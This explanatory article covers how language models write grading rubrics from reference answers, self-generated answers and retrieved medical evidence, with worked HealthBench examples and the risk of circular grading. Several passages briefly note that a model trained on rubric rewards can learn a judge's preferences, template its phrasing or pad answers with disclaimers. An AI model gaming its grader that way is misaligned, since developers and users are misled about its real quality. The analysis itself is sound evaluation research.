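# Using language models to write grading criteria from reference answers and knowledge bases, and the risk of circular grading

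## Rubrics, reference answers and model judges

Developers of large language models need a way to tell good replies from bad ones. This is easy for arithmetic, which has one right answer, and for computer programs, which can be tested. But most requests are open-ended, such as those for medical advice, a summary of a contract or a research report. Many different replies would be acceptable, and there is no answer key. Developers commonly grade such replies against a rubric, which is a written list of requirements, and have a second language model decide which requirements each reply meets. Increasingly, a language model also writes the rubric, working from an existing good answer or from documents it retrieves.

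*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through the grading of one reply to a case from HealthBench, a test of medical replies that OpenAI released in 2025. In the case, a clinician is unsure what to do next for a patient with hemophilia who has a large bleed into a joint. The team has given factor replacement (the clotting protein that the patient lacks), but the patient's blood pressure keeps dropping and the swelling is getting worse.

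An obvious way to grade a reply is to compare it with a reference answer, which an expert or a model has written and graders treat as good. A program that looks for an exact match will miss replies that say the same thing in different words. "Call the rapid response team now" and "Get ICU staff to the bedside immediately" give much the same instruction but share only the word "the". Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are less strict because they count overlapping runs of words. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that these measures still miss specialised meaning, break when the phrasing changes and offer no explanation for the grade. Matching can also give a wrong reply a high score, since a reply that copies the reference except for a tenfold error in one drug dose would match almost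 perfectly.

Asking a person or a model for a mark from 1 to 10 avoids the problem of wording, but it is unclear what a 6 means. The grader could have taken off four points for a missing emergency call or for a cold tone, and another grader may use the scale differently. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts this calibration problem among the known weaknesses of numeric scoring. The main alternative is to show the judge two replies and ask which is better. This avoids the scale, but the order of the replies can affect the verdict.

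### From criteria to a score

A criterion is one requirement that an answer either meets or fails, worded so that a grader can check it separately from the others. Each criterion has a weight, which is a number of points based on how much it matters. A rubric is the list of criteria and their weights for one question. The word comes from schools, where a rubric may also be a graded scale with a description for each level, but here it means only a list of yes-or-no criteria.

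The rubric for the bleeding patient has four criteria. Ravichandran and colleagues graded Reply A below, which came from their own company's medical assistant. Reply B is invented and differs only in opening with a call for help.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | not met | met |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | met | not met |
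| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | met | met |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | not met | not met |

The second criterion describes a fault, so a reply that "meets" it loses points. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the usual formula:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

The score is s(y) = Σ wₖ v(cₖ, y) ÷ Σ max(wₖ, 0), where v is 1 if reply y meets criterion cₖ and 0 if it does not. The positive weights here add up to 25. Reply A earns 7 and loses 10, so it scores −3/25, or −0.12. Reply B earns 17 and scores 0.68. The whole gap comes from one sentence missing from Reply A, because the first two criteria test for nearly the same thing and the omission lowers the score twice. The physicians presumably wanted this. The weights also reflect a medical judgment, separate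 from the wording of the criteria.

The average score depends partly on how negative scores are handled. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets the score for a single conversation fall below zero, whereas the procedure Ravichandran and colleagues published raises any negative score to zero. *InclusionMed* (2026), which ran models on the successor test HealthBench Professional, adjusted for the length of each reply and then clipped only the final average. With the same verdicts, replies A and B average 0.28 if the negative score stands and 0.34 if it is raised to zero.

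A summed score also lets easy points make up for missed hard ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each, separated generic criteria (disclaimers, polite communication, standard safety checks) from those about the clinical content of the case. Across 11 models, replies met 60.2% of the generic criteria and 38.8% of the clinical ones. A middling total can hide that gap, though it is visible in the individual verdicts.

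The evidence is mixed on whether splitting a judgment into criteria makes it more accurate. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of prompting a model to grade, using four collections of open-ended answers that experts had graded. The model's scores were closest to the experts' when the prompt contained the whole rubric and asked for one score. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than the simpler methods. The stronger argument for criteria is that people can inspect them, dispute them and see why a reply lost points.

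### Author, judge and candidate

This kind of grading involves a rubric author, who writes the criteria, a judge, who decides whether an answer meets each one, and a candidate, the model or system whose answer is graded. The rubric author also needs a source, which may be professional experience, a reference answer, an earlier rubric, or a knowledge base (a collection of documents or records that the author searches for relevant material).

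The judge often receives very little information. Tkachenko and colleagues give the judge, which they call the verifier, only the reply and a single criterion, without the question. According to Pombal and colleagues, the HealthBench judge has no access to the criteria's weights. With this design, the judge should not need to be an expert, because the rubric supplies the expert knowledge and the judge only has to recognise whether the reply contains what the criterion requires. But an error or gap in the rubric carries through to the score, even if the judge is careful.

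One model can fill several of these roles. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics for one arm of an experiment and to judge the final answers from every arm, although it judged them against criteria that physicians had written. Pombal and colleagues had twelve models judge replies from the same twelve, so each model graded its own replies as well as those of the others. Such overlaps can lead to circular grading, in which a good score may partly reflect what the candidate and its graders have in common.

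### HealthBench

HealthBench is the standard example of a human-written rubric collection, and many later papers test their methods on it. It has 5,000 conversations about health, some with a member of the public and some with a professional. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model being graded writes the next turn. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that the work involved 262 physicians and produced 48,562 criteria. The physicians came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

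Weights run from −10 to +10. Every conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergency referrals or global health, and every criterion to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. A developer can therefore see that a model is accurate but incomplete, which an overall score would not show. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the benchmark to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Each summary was graded on a median of 12 criteria, and about three in ten of all the criteria described content to avoid.

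GPT-4.1 is the judge, and OpenAI checked its verdicts against 60,896 physician grades on 29,511 replies. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the judge's accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so always answering "met" cannot earn a high score. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 equalled or beat the average physician in five of the seven themes and never fell into the bottom third. This is a good result, but the physicians' grades cover only the 34 consensus criteria, so the check has little direct bearing on the tens of thousands of criteria specific to single conversations.

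Doctors also sometimes disagree on whether a reply meets a criterion. *ClinConsensus* had two separate groups of physicians grade the same replies, and each group made 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the groups on the same measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the replies. Much of the disagreement was over replies that were broadly sensible but left an emergency threshold or a follow-up plan implicit.

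### Comparing models and training them

Developers use rubric scores in two ways. The older is to compare models by averaging each model's scores over a set of questions and ranking the results. Anyone who changes the rubric will want to know whether the ranking changes too. Rank correlation measures how closely two gradings agree on the order of the same answers, from 1 for an identical order to −1 for a reversed one. Suppose experts order four answers A, B, C, D and a rubric orders them A, C, B, D. Spearman's rho, which is based on the differences in position, is 0.8. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs are in the same order, is 0.67.

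Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a benchmark of legal work, in which rubric scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.15 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.91 for asking which of two answers was better. Law may be an unusually bad case for rubrics, but a detailed list of criteria doesn't guarantee a sound ranking.

Rubrics are now routinely used to compare models. Chen and colleagues list 28 benchmarks that use them, in fields from medicine, law and finance to audio editing and slide design. Experts alone wrote the criteria for 14, people and models together for 11, and models alone for three. Rubrics written entirely by models are therefore still rare in public benchmarks.

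The second use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned more. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a program can check the result, and a rubric extends the method to questions that a program can't check. In the version Yang and colleagues use, the model in training writes several answers to one prompt, and a judge tests each answer against the relevant criteria. Each desirable criterion the answer meets counts +1, each fault counts −1, and the reward is the average over all the criteria. Reply A above would earn 0 and Reply B 0.5. The training algorithm compares each answer with the others in its group and adjusts the model toward those that did better, so answers like Reply B would become more likely and answers like Reply A less likely. A penalty stops the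 model from drifting too far from its starting point.

Rubric-based training has spread quickly since Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method that draws its criteria from reference answers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list 19 methods for text, speech, images and agents that carry out long tasks. They also find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on four Chinese model lines, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, although the companies document the practice only in part. A bad criterion does more harm in training than in a benchmark. One that rewards disclaimers would shift a few benchmark scores slightly, but in training it pushes the model toward writing disclaimers. Yang and colleagues name this as a risk of the method, along with templated phrasing.

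### What expert rubrics cost

The 262 physicians behind HealthBench wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations. A criterion about calling the rapid response team for a joint bleed is useless for a question about headaches, so each new question needs its own criteria. Yang and colleagues call this the main obstacle to training on such rubrics, since there are far more prompts than any panel of doctors could cover.

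Chen and colleagues collect figures on the human labour behind several benchmarks. ResearchRubrics, a benchmark for long research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work for roughly 2,600 criteria, a little over an hour each. ExpertLongBench, which covers long professional documents, needed more than ten hours of expert time per task. PRBench drew on 182 legal and financial professionals. At an hour each, HealthBench's criteria would have taken about 24 years of full-time work. The physicians who wrote them may well have been faster, but the scale of the work explains why developers look for other ways to produce criteria.

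Rubrics also become less useful as models improve. Tkachenko and colleagues want a rubric to have "headroom", meaning it should still separate good replies from better ones when stronger models arrive. Once every model meets a criterion, developers can't use it to tell which model is best, and somebody has to write a harder one.

A language model can draft a rubric in a single call, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but the drafts are often poor. Tkachenko and colleagues report that a model given only the question tends to write criteria too shallow to separate strong replies from weak ones, and some that favour the worse reply. This is a good reason to give the model more to work from, and a reference answer is the simplest addition.

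## Writing criteria from a reference answer

A model that has only the question must work out what a good answer would contain before it can write criteria. With a reference answer, it can pick out the facts, steps and advice in that answer and turn each into a requirement. The best-known version of this method is in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The team, at the data company Scale AI, used the rubrics to train a small model in medicine and science.

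### From an answer to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues give a language model a question and its reference answer and ask it for 7 to 20 rubric items, with more for complex questions. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. The description must be specific enough for a non-expert to check without looking anything up. One sample item in the prompt requires a response to name a CT scan without contrast as the most sensitive test for a stone in the ureter. They tell the model that the reference answer is ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and that it should be used only as guidance.

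Each description starts with one of four labels. Essential items are critical facts or safety checks, and an answer that lacks one is invalid. Important items cover key reasoning and completeness, and Optional items cover helpful extras. A Pitfall is a mistake or omission common on that question. The rubric author also gives each item a number, from 1 to 5 for the first three labels and −1 or −2 for pitfalls. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced those numbers with a fixed weight for each label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

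OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote rubrics this way for about 20,000 medical questions, and its o3-mini did so for about 20,000 science questions. The rubrics average 7.5 items, so most must be at or near the minimum of seven.

One of the medical questions concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is too acidic. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer starts from his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, which the question puts at 40. Multiplying this by his weight and by 0.3 gives a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), the unit for the dose. Because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous, the reference then recommends only about 150 mEq to begin with. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven items:

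| Item | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × weight × 0.3) | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
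| Avoids the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Gunjal and colleagues combine the verdicts in two ways. In the first, explicit aggregation, the judge checks each item separately, and the score is the usual weight of the items met divided by the total weight. The seven weights here add up to 5.3, so an answer that meets every item except the one about the first dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

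The meaning of the missing 0.19 depends on whether other doses are acceptable. The reference includes no calculation leading from 780 mEq to 150 mEq, only a remark that the smaller figure fits safe clinical guidelines. A common rule of thumb is to give half the calculated amount first, which here would be 390 mEq. If a doctor would accept either dose, the 0.19 measures only how far the candidate's choice differs from the reference writer's. If 390 mEq would be dangerous, a loss of 0.19 is far too small, since the prompt defines an Essential item as one an answer cannot do without. The formula cannot represent that requirement. An answer that gave only the right dose would score 0.19, or 0.36 if the judge also credited it with avoiding the pitfall, while the answer with the wrong dose still gets 0.81.

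The pitfall's weight is positive because Gunjal and colleagues assume a positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. But in their prompt they tell the rubric author to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". GPT-4o followed the prompt and wrote an item describing an answer that gives the full calculated amount and does not mention the risks. A judge that took this item literally would award 0.9 for recommending all 780 mEq without a warning.

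In the second method, implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This produced better models overall than the weighted sum, which fits the finding by Dev and colleagues that a judge with the whole rubric in its prompt comes closest to experts' scores. However, a single score doesn't show which items the answer failed.

### How much the reference helps

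Gunjal and colleagues measured the reference's contribution by training the same small model several times. The model was Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, and it practised on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini marked them from 1 to 10. The runs differed in what the judge had in front of it. Each trained model then answered 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4o-mini graded against the physicians' criteria. These were the final scores:

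| What guided the judge during training | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model had written | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top right cell, the judge compared each answer directly with the reference. In the bottom right, it saw only a rubric written from the reference. A reference alone, or a rubric written without one, improved on the unaided judge by about 8 points, and a rubric written from the reference improved on it by 12. So a developer who already has reference answers can get much of the benefit by showing them to the judge, although turning them into criteria adds another 4 points.

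Another run used the physicians' own rubrics for the training conversations and reached 34.8%. The generated rubrics did at least as well, even though the physicians' rubrics came from the same collection as the test criteria. This is surprisingly good, given that model-written rubrics in *RubricBench* (2026) missed nearly half of the critical constraints.

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Gunjal and colleagues give no margins of error for their HealthBench scores. As a rough guide, *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard error of about one point in a similar experiment on 500 HealthBench conversations. With 1,000 conversations, the difference between two models would also have a standard error of about one point. So the 3.9-point gain from adding a reference is probably real, but the 1.1-point lead over the physicians' rubrics could easily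 be chance. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats direct comparison with the reference, but the scores of 32.0% and 31.7% are too close to support that.

The standard error also leaves out variation between training runs. Gunjal and colleagues report 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another for what appears to be the same setup, in which o3-mini wrote the rubrics with access to reference answers. In the second comparison, they removed parts of the rubric to see which mattered. Keeping only the Essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, so the additional items seem to help. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, so the labels had no visible benefit. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write weak pitfalls because writing good ones requires anticipating how answers will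 fail. A reference answer helps little with this because it shows only what a good answer looks like.

Access to reference answers mattered more than which model wrote the rubrics. When Gunjal and colleagues withheld the references, rubrics written by GPT-4o produced the best model, which scored 34.2%. Rubrics by five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. The size of the model writing the rubrics made little difference, with rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leading to a score of 31.9% and those by a 72-billion-parameter one to 32.7%. Giving o3-mini the references raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger gain than switching to any of the other models without references. The comparison did not test GPT-4o with references, so it is unclear whether it would gain as much.

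These results come from one small model and one judge. A 7-billion-parameter model reaches 36% on HealthBench mostly by learning to include things it used to leave out, and a rubric that teaches this may not help to distinguish two strong answers. GPT-4o-mini also scored the answers both in training and in the final evaluation, so a model that learned this judge's preferences would look better than it is. The physicians' criteria reduce this problem, and so does the finding that models trained with science rubrics also did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions graded with an answer key. The relative gain over training with an unaided judge was up to 7% there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. Some of the improvement is therefore real, but the gain confirmed by the answer key is much smaller.

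Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges without training a model. They took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. People checked that the new versions were worse. Judges of every size picked the better answer most often with a rubric based on a reference, less often with a rubric written without one, and least often with no rubric. Small judges gained the most. However, the approved answers appear to be the same ones that served as references. If so, the rubric author wrote each rubric from the better answer in the pair and listed its contents, and the judge only had to detect that some were missing. A harder test would use pairs in which the rubric author had access to neither answer.

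### Errors inherited from the reference

A rubric author that doesn't check its reference will copy any mistakes in it. The bicarbonate question probably contains one. The patient's stated pH of 7.05 and bicarbonate of 5 imply a base deficit of about 23 by the standard equation, but the question gives 40. The reference uses 40 without comment, so the rubric requires a result of 780 mEq. A candidate who noticed the problem and recalculated would get about 450 mEq and lose the points for showing the steps to 780. The judge is unlikely to catch this because it checks whether the number is there.

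A correct reference can also mislead when it is only one of several good answers. While developing a method for generating and refining rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues tried a step in which a model compared a candidate's answer with an expert's, listed the flaws, and turned any that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, which would penalise valid alternatives. The team lists the step among the approaches that fell short.

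*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) offers a test for such criteria. A model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion but meets the rest of the rubric, and a comparison model compares it with a version that also meets the criterion. If the two are equally good, the criterion is unnecessary. The paper gives the example of a multiple-choice question about prime numbers, where a criterion requires two steps of reasoning. An answer can justify the right choice in one step by pointing out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, so the criterion is unnecessary. For the bicarbonate rubric, the same test would compare a careful answer recommending 150 mEq with an equally careful one recommending something else. This would work only if the comparison model could identify which doses were safe.

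Sometimes the reference answer contains too little to supply the criteria. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, with reference to polarity and solubility constants, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) could affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence that correctly picks ethanol. o3-mini produced seven items for this question, again with a total weight of 5.3, but only the first comes from the reference. The other six, which carry 81% of the weight, come from the wording of the question and o3-mini's knowledge of chemistry.

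One of the seven items, rated Important, requires the answer to explain how "immulcifiers" modify solubility, with an example. It carries 0.7 of the 5.3 points, or 13%. A candidate answer about emulsifiers might earn those points, depending on how strictly the judge read the criterion. An answer that said the word doesn't exist, which is arguably the most helpful response, would probably lose them. The answer most certain to earn them would repeat the mistake and invent an explanation. The reference didn't prompt this item, and it contained nothing that o3-mini could have used to catch the mistake.

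The boric acid reference would also do badly on the rubric it helped create. It scores 0.19 for meeting the first item, or 0.36 if it also avoids the pitfall. This is an extreme case, but expert answers written with more care have the same problem. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on its own criteria. They gave these answers to their rubric author as examples, not as model answers. One explanation is that it's easier to list everything a good reply should cover than to write a reply that covers it all.

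When Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 to imitate expert answers, it scored only 20.4% on HealthBench, the lowest of all their methods, compared with 35.9% when they used rubrics based on references. An answer can therefore be a useful source of criteria even when training a model to imitate it works poorly. The rubric author takes the relevant facts from the answer and adds requirements that the expert left out, so the expert did not supply or approve everything in the rubric.

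Models write many reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues say that experts or stronger models wrote the ones they used for direct comparison. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, show how a careless instruction can spoil a model-written reference. They study automatic marking of students' short answers, and some of the datasets they use lack sample solutions or marking guides. For one dataset, they told GPT-4o-mini to write sample solutions that were complete but only one sentence long.

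One question in that dataset asks students to list and describe four major steps in protein synthesis, starting with messenger RNA leaving the nucleus. The generated solution describes the RNA leaving the nucleus and entering the cytoplasm, where it serves as a template. This covers one step, or two if counted generously. On the dataset's four-band scale, the solution would fall in the second-lowest band, for answers with "one or two key elements".

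For four other datasets, GPT-4o-mini wrote rubrics in the school sense, with a description of each score level. Sun and colleagues gave it the question, the reference answers and up to ten real student answers from each level. Including student answers is a good idea because they show how human markers used the scale, which a reference answer alone can't show. The results were still uneven. In one question about an electric circuit, the correct explanation for a voltage reading is that a gap separates two terminals. A student who wrote that the terminals were connected got the lowest score. In its description of that level, GPT-4o-mini wrote that such answers show "a basic recognition of the connection" and faulted them only for lacking detail, so it treated a false statement as vague but true. Sun and colleagues name the quality of the generated descriptions as a central limitation of their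 work, since the model had no information about the teachers' curriculum or grading policies.

### References made from the model's own attempts

Jayalath and colleagues do without outside references altogether. Their method, Compute as Teacher, builds a reference from the answers of the model in training. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. The model in training writes eight answers.
2. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one, keeping the main points and reconciling differences.
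3. The frozen copy turns the combined answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria.
4. A separate judge, GPT-4o, checks each of the eight answers against each criterion. An answer's reward is the fraction it meets, so four out of five earns 0.8.

The reasoning is that the eight answers tend to differ where the model is unsure. One may include a warning that the others omit, and another may have the better explanation, so the combined answer can be better than any of the eight. There is some evidence for this from mathematics, where answers can be checked. On 500 competition problems, the combined answer differed from the most common of the eight answers 5% to 7% of the time, and it was right in more than 80% of those cases.

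Jayalath and colleagues trained three small models in this way on HealthBench conversations and tested them on 500 others, where GPT-4o graded their answers against the physicians' rubrics. They also trained versions of each model with the physicians' rubrics instead of the generated ones, and other versions with a judge that compared answers directly with the combined answer.

| Model | Before training | Trained on generated rubrics | Trained on physicians' rubrics | Trained by direct comparison |
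|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35% | 43% | 39% | 39% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39% | 43% | 43% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 38% | 40% | 18% |

The generated rubrics did better than the physicians' on one model, tied on another and did slightly worse on the third. Direct comparison did much worse on Llama, but this version of it was weak because the judge could only decide whether two answers were equivalent, and two open-ended medical answers hardly ever are. Gunjal and colleagues' score from 1 to 10 is a fairer baseline, and rubrics outperformed it by a smaller margin.

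In a smaller experiment with Llama, the trained model scored 38% when the frozen copy wrote its criteria from the combined answer, and 34% when it wrote them from the question alone. Gunjal and colleagues got about the same gain from adding a reference, and attributed it to the expert knowledge in the reference. But the combined answer contains no expert knowledge, only what a small model already knew. The two experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but part of the benefit of a reference may come from giving the rubric author a worked-out answer to look at, whoever wrote it.

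A gain in training is therefore weak evidence that the reference was right. If all eight attempts share a mistake, the combined answer will nearly always contain it too. The combined answer was correct despite eight wrong attempts on only about 1% of the mathematics problems. Medical advice has no answer key to reveal a shared mistake, and criteria written from the combined answer would reward it. Training also stalls once the eight answers agree, because the combined answer is then no better than any of them.

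Jayalath and colleagues print some of the generated criteria, and one set shows how invented content can become a requirement. The user asks for a formal hospital admission note on a 71-year-old man with a stroke and supplies details including weakness on his left side, the scan result, some blood tests, the blood thinner he takes and his family history. The criteria require the note to list a statin among his medicines and to record no recent travel, chest pain, diabetes or recent falls. The user mentioned none of these, so a note would lose points unless it included made-up facts about the patient.

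The extra findings presumably entered through one of the eight attempts or when the frozen copy combined them, since admission notes usually include such lines. The error was hard to catch because the prompt for writing criteria contains the combined answer but not the user's message, so the frozen copy could not distinguish reported findings from invented ones. The prompt for combining answers also leaves out the message. Jayalath and colleagues found that including it there made almost no difference, but they tested this on mathematics problems. The prompt for writing criteria also instructs the model to make a high score "extremely difficult", which encourages it to add detail. Supplying the user's message at both steps would be an easy change.

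### Checking the reference before using it

Developers' prompts differ in how far they let the model writing the rubric question the reference. For *RubricHub* (2026), a large collection of generated rubrics, the model is told to write 3 to 25 criteria that penalise an answer for failing to respond to the question or to match the reference's quality. The prompt describes the reference as "authoritative context, not content to be copied". This guards against criteria that merely repeat the reference's wording, but the word "authoritative" discourages the model from doubting what the reference says.

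*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its benchmark, PhysAssistBench, tests whether a model can help a doctor by searching hospital records and questioning a simulated patient. It has 1,296 questions, each with its own rubric. The rubric author receives the question, the data from the patient's record and a reference answer, and writes three to six criteria for most questions. It is instructed to verify the reference's conclusions before repeating them and, if a claim is debatable, to write a criterion that checks the reasoning and leaves the conclusion open.

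Other rules specify how far an answer may differ from the reference. When the task is to enter a prescription or an order, the criteria must accept clinically equivalent values, such as another name for the same drug or a dose within a suitable range, and must include one item that fails any answer with a dangerous value. For facts that the record settles, the criteria must require the exact figure. For example, a criterion should say that the answer gives creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL, not merely that it mentions creatinine.

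These rules would improve the bicarbonate rubric. The criterion about the first dose could give credit for choosing a cautious partial dose and explaining why, or it could accept a range, with a separate item to fail any clearly unsafe dose. A candidate recommending 390 mEq would then gain or lose points for a medical reason. The rule about verifying conclusions might have led the rubric author to question the base deficit of 40. But the rules depend on the rubric author being able to tell which claims are debatable and which doses are dangerous. A model that makes the same mistake as the reference answer will confirm the mistake and include it in the rubric.

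The references in PhysAssistBench also come from a model, which makes checking them more important. Du and colleagues have one model write each reference from the retrieved records and another review it for invented values, contradictions, unsafe advice and gaps. They instruct the reviewing model to be lenient about small omissions and show it only about the first 800 characters of each record. About 10% of the questions failed this review even after retries. *ARES* (2026) instead has a model write the question, reference answer and rubric together from one source document. This should prevent mismatches like the one-sentence solution to a four-step question, but a mistake in the document, or in the model's reading of it, could end up in all three.

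People also checked the PhysAssistBench rubrics. Eight annotators with experience in medical AI and language research went through every question and revised only 8% of the criteria. For the rubrics, their task was to confirm that each criterion matched the reference answer, so a criterion that repeated a wrong reference would pass.

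## Writing criteria from retrieved documents and knowledge bases

A language model that writes a rubric may share mistakes with its reference answer. The obvious remedy is to let the model search the web or a knowledge base and write criteria from what it finds.

How much retrieval improves a rubric depends on what the model writing it retrieves. Evidence about the subject, such as a clinical guideline or a drug reference, can supply a dose the model would otherwise omit or get wrong. But a guideline covers everyone with a condition, so the model still has to select the facts that matter to the particular user.

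In tests of systems that search before they answer, the model that writes the rubric can read the same documents as the systems being tested. Its criteria can then cover events from after its training, and they won't require facts that none of the systems could have found. However, errors in the documents will carry over into the criteria, and if the documents lack something important, the rubric and the systems' answers will probably both omit it.

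A model writing a rubric can also retrieve rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions. These show how specific the experts' criteria are, which faults they penalise and how they distribute the points. The model learns more from them about what makes a good rubric than about the subject, and some of their requirements may not suit the new question.

### Criteria from medical evidence

Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, built a pipeline that writes a rubric for a medical question from evidence it finds online. (The team, at University College London, is separate from the one behind the survey by Chen, Han and colleagues.) Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, carries out nearly every step:

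1. **Search.** The model writes three to five queries aimed at approved sites. These include public health bodies such as the CDC and WHO, the British guideline body NICE, drug references, patient pages from the NHS and the Mayo Clinic, and PubMed. A smaller model ranks the results, and the top five excerpts go forward.
2. **Evidence synthesis.** The model combines the excerpts into one block. It notes disagreements between sources, pulls out recommendations, numbers and warning signs, and records a web address for each excerpt.
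3. **Atomic facts.** It splits the block into single statements and drops those that have nothing to do with the question. It must keep every warning and contraindication, however remote.
4. **User constraints.** Separately, it infers how much the user knows, what tone would suit them, and what information a safe answer would need that the user hasn't given.
5. **Draft.** From the facts and constraints it writes fewer than 15 criteria, with weights from −10 to +10. Every warning must have a criterion with a large weight.
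6. **Audit.** It compares the draft with the facts and constraints, adds criteria for anything missing, deletes unsupported ones and merges overlapping ones until there are at most 20. The instructions prefer an extra criterion to a missing one.

In one test question, a 74-year-old with mild heart trouble asked how long they were likely to live. The pipeline produced 15 criteria. A reply earns 8 points for asking what kind of heart trouble it is, 10 for mentioning warning signs such as chest pain and asking about them, and 10 for not predicting a specific life expectancy without enough information. These criteria are sensible, but a reply also earns 5 points for acknowledging that cardiovascular disease is a major cause of death in both women and men, which reads like general public health information and does little to answer the question. No criterion rewards giving the average remaining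 life expectancy at 74, which a helpful doctor might well mention while explaining that it is only an average.

Chen and colleagues measured what share of physician-written criteria the generated rubrics covered, using HealthBench questions with eight to ten such criteria each. GPT-4.1 judged coverage. The pipeline's rubrics covered 50.20% of the criteria, compared with 40.84% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone. On LLMEval-Med, a benchmark based on Chinese clinical records, the pipeline covered 31.90%, only 3.15 points more than GPT-4o. This may be partly because the list of approved sites includes no Chinese guidelines.

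Precision was 29.24%, so about seven in ten generated criteria matched nothing the physicians wrote. Some of these may be good criteria that the physicians left out, but all of them affect the score. The rules about keeping every warning and preferring extra criteria probably explain some of the excess.

The coverage figures also depend heavily on the judge:

| Judge of coverage | Six general criteria | GPT-4o, question only | Pipeline |
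|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.22% | 40.84% | 50.20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.43% | 31.75% | 42.82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.53% | 34.05% | 41.18% |

The pipeline leads with all three judges, so its advantage is fairly convincing, but the level of coverage is much less certain. The six general criteria are the same for every question and require things like medical accuracy and clear communication. Llama apparently counted such criteria as covering specific medical facts, while GPT-4.1 hardly ever did.

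Most of the coverage does not seem to depend on the retrieved evidence. Chen and colleagues removed one step at a time and measured coverage with Llama as the judge. Removing the step that infers the user's constraints lowered coverage from 41.18% to 26.58%, below that of GPT-4o's rubrics. Removing the step that writes targeted searches lowered it only to 38.09%, removing the audit to 39.17%, and removing the splitting into facts to 40.78%. Physicians often want a reply to ask for missing information or to suit a worried user, and a model can infer much of this from the question without searching.

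Evidence should help more in catching factual errors. To test this, Chen and colleagues paired good answers with copies that differed in one critical clinical fact. A judge then compared the two answers in each pair:

| Rubric given to the judge | Correct answer won | Tie | Average gap in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 0.83 | 0.794 |
| Six general criteria | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.88 | 0.920 |
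| GPT-4o, question only | 30.4% | 68.6% | 4.97 | 0.975 |
| Pipeline | 38.2% | 61.8% | 8.66 | 0.977 |

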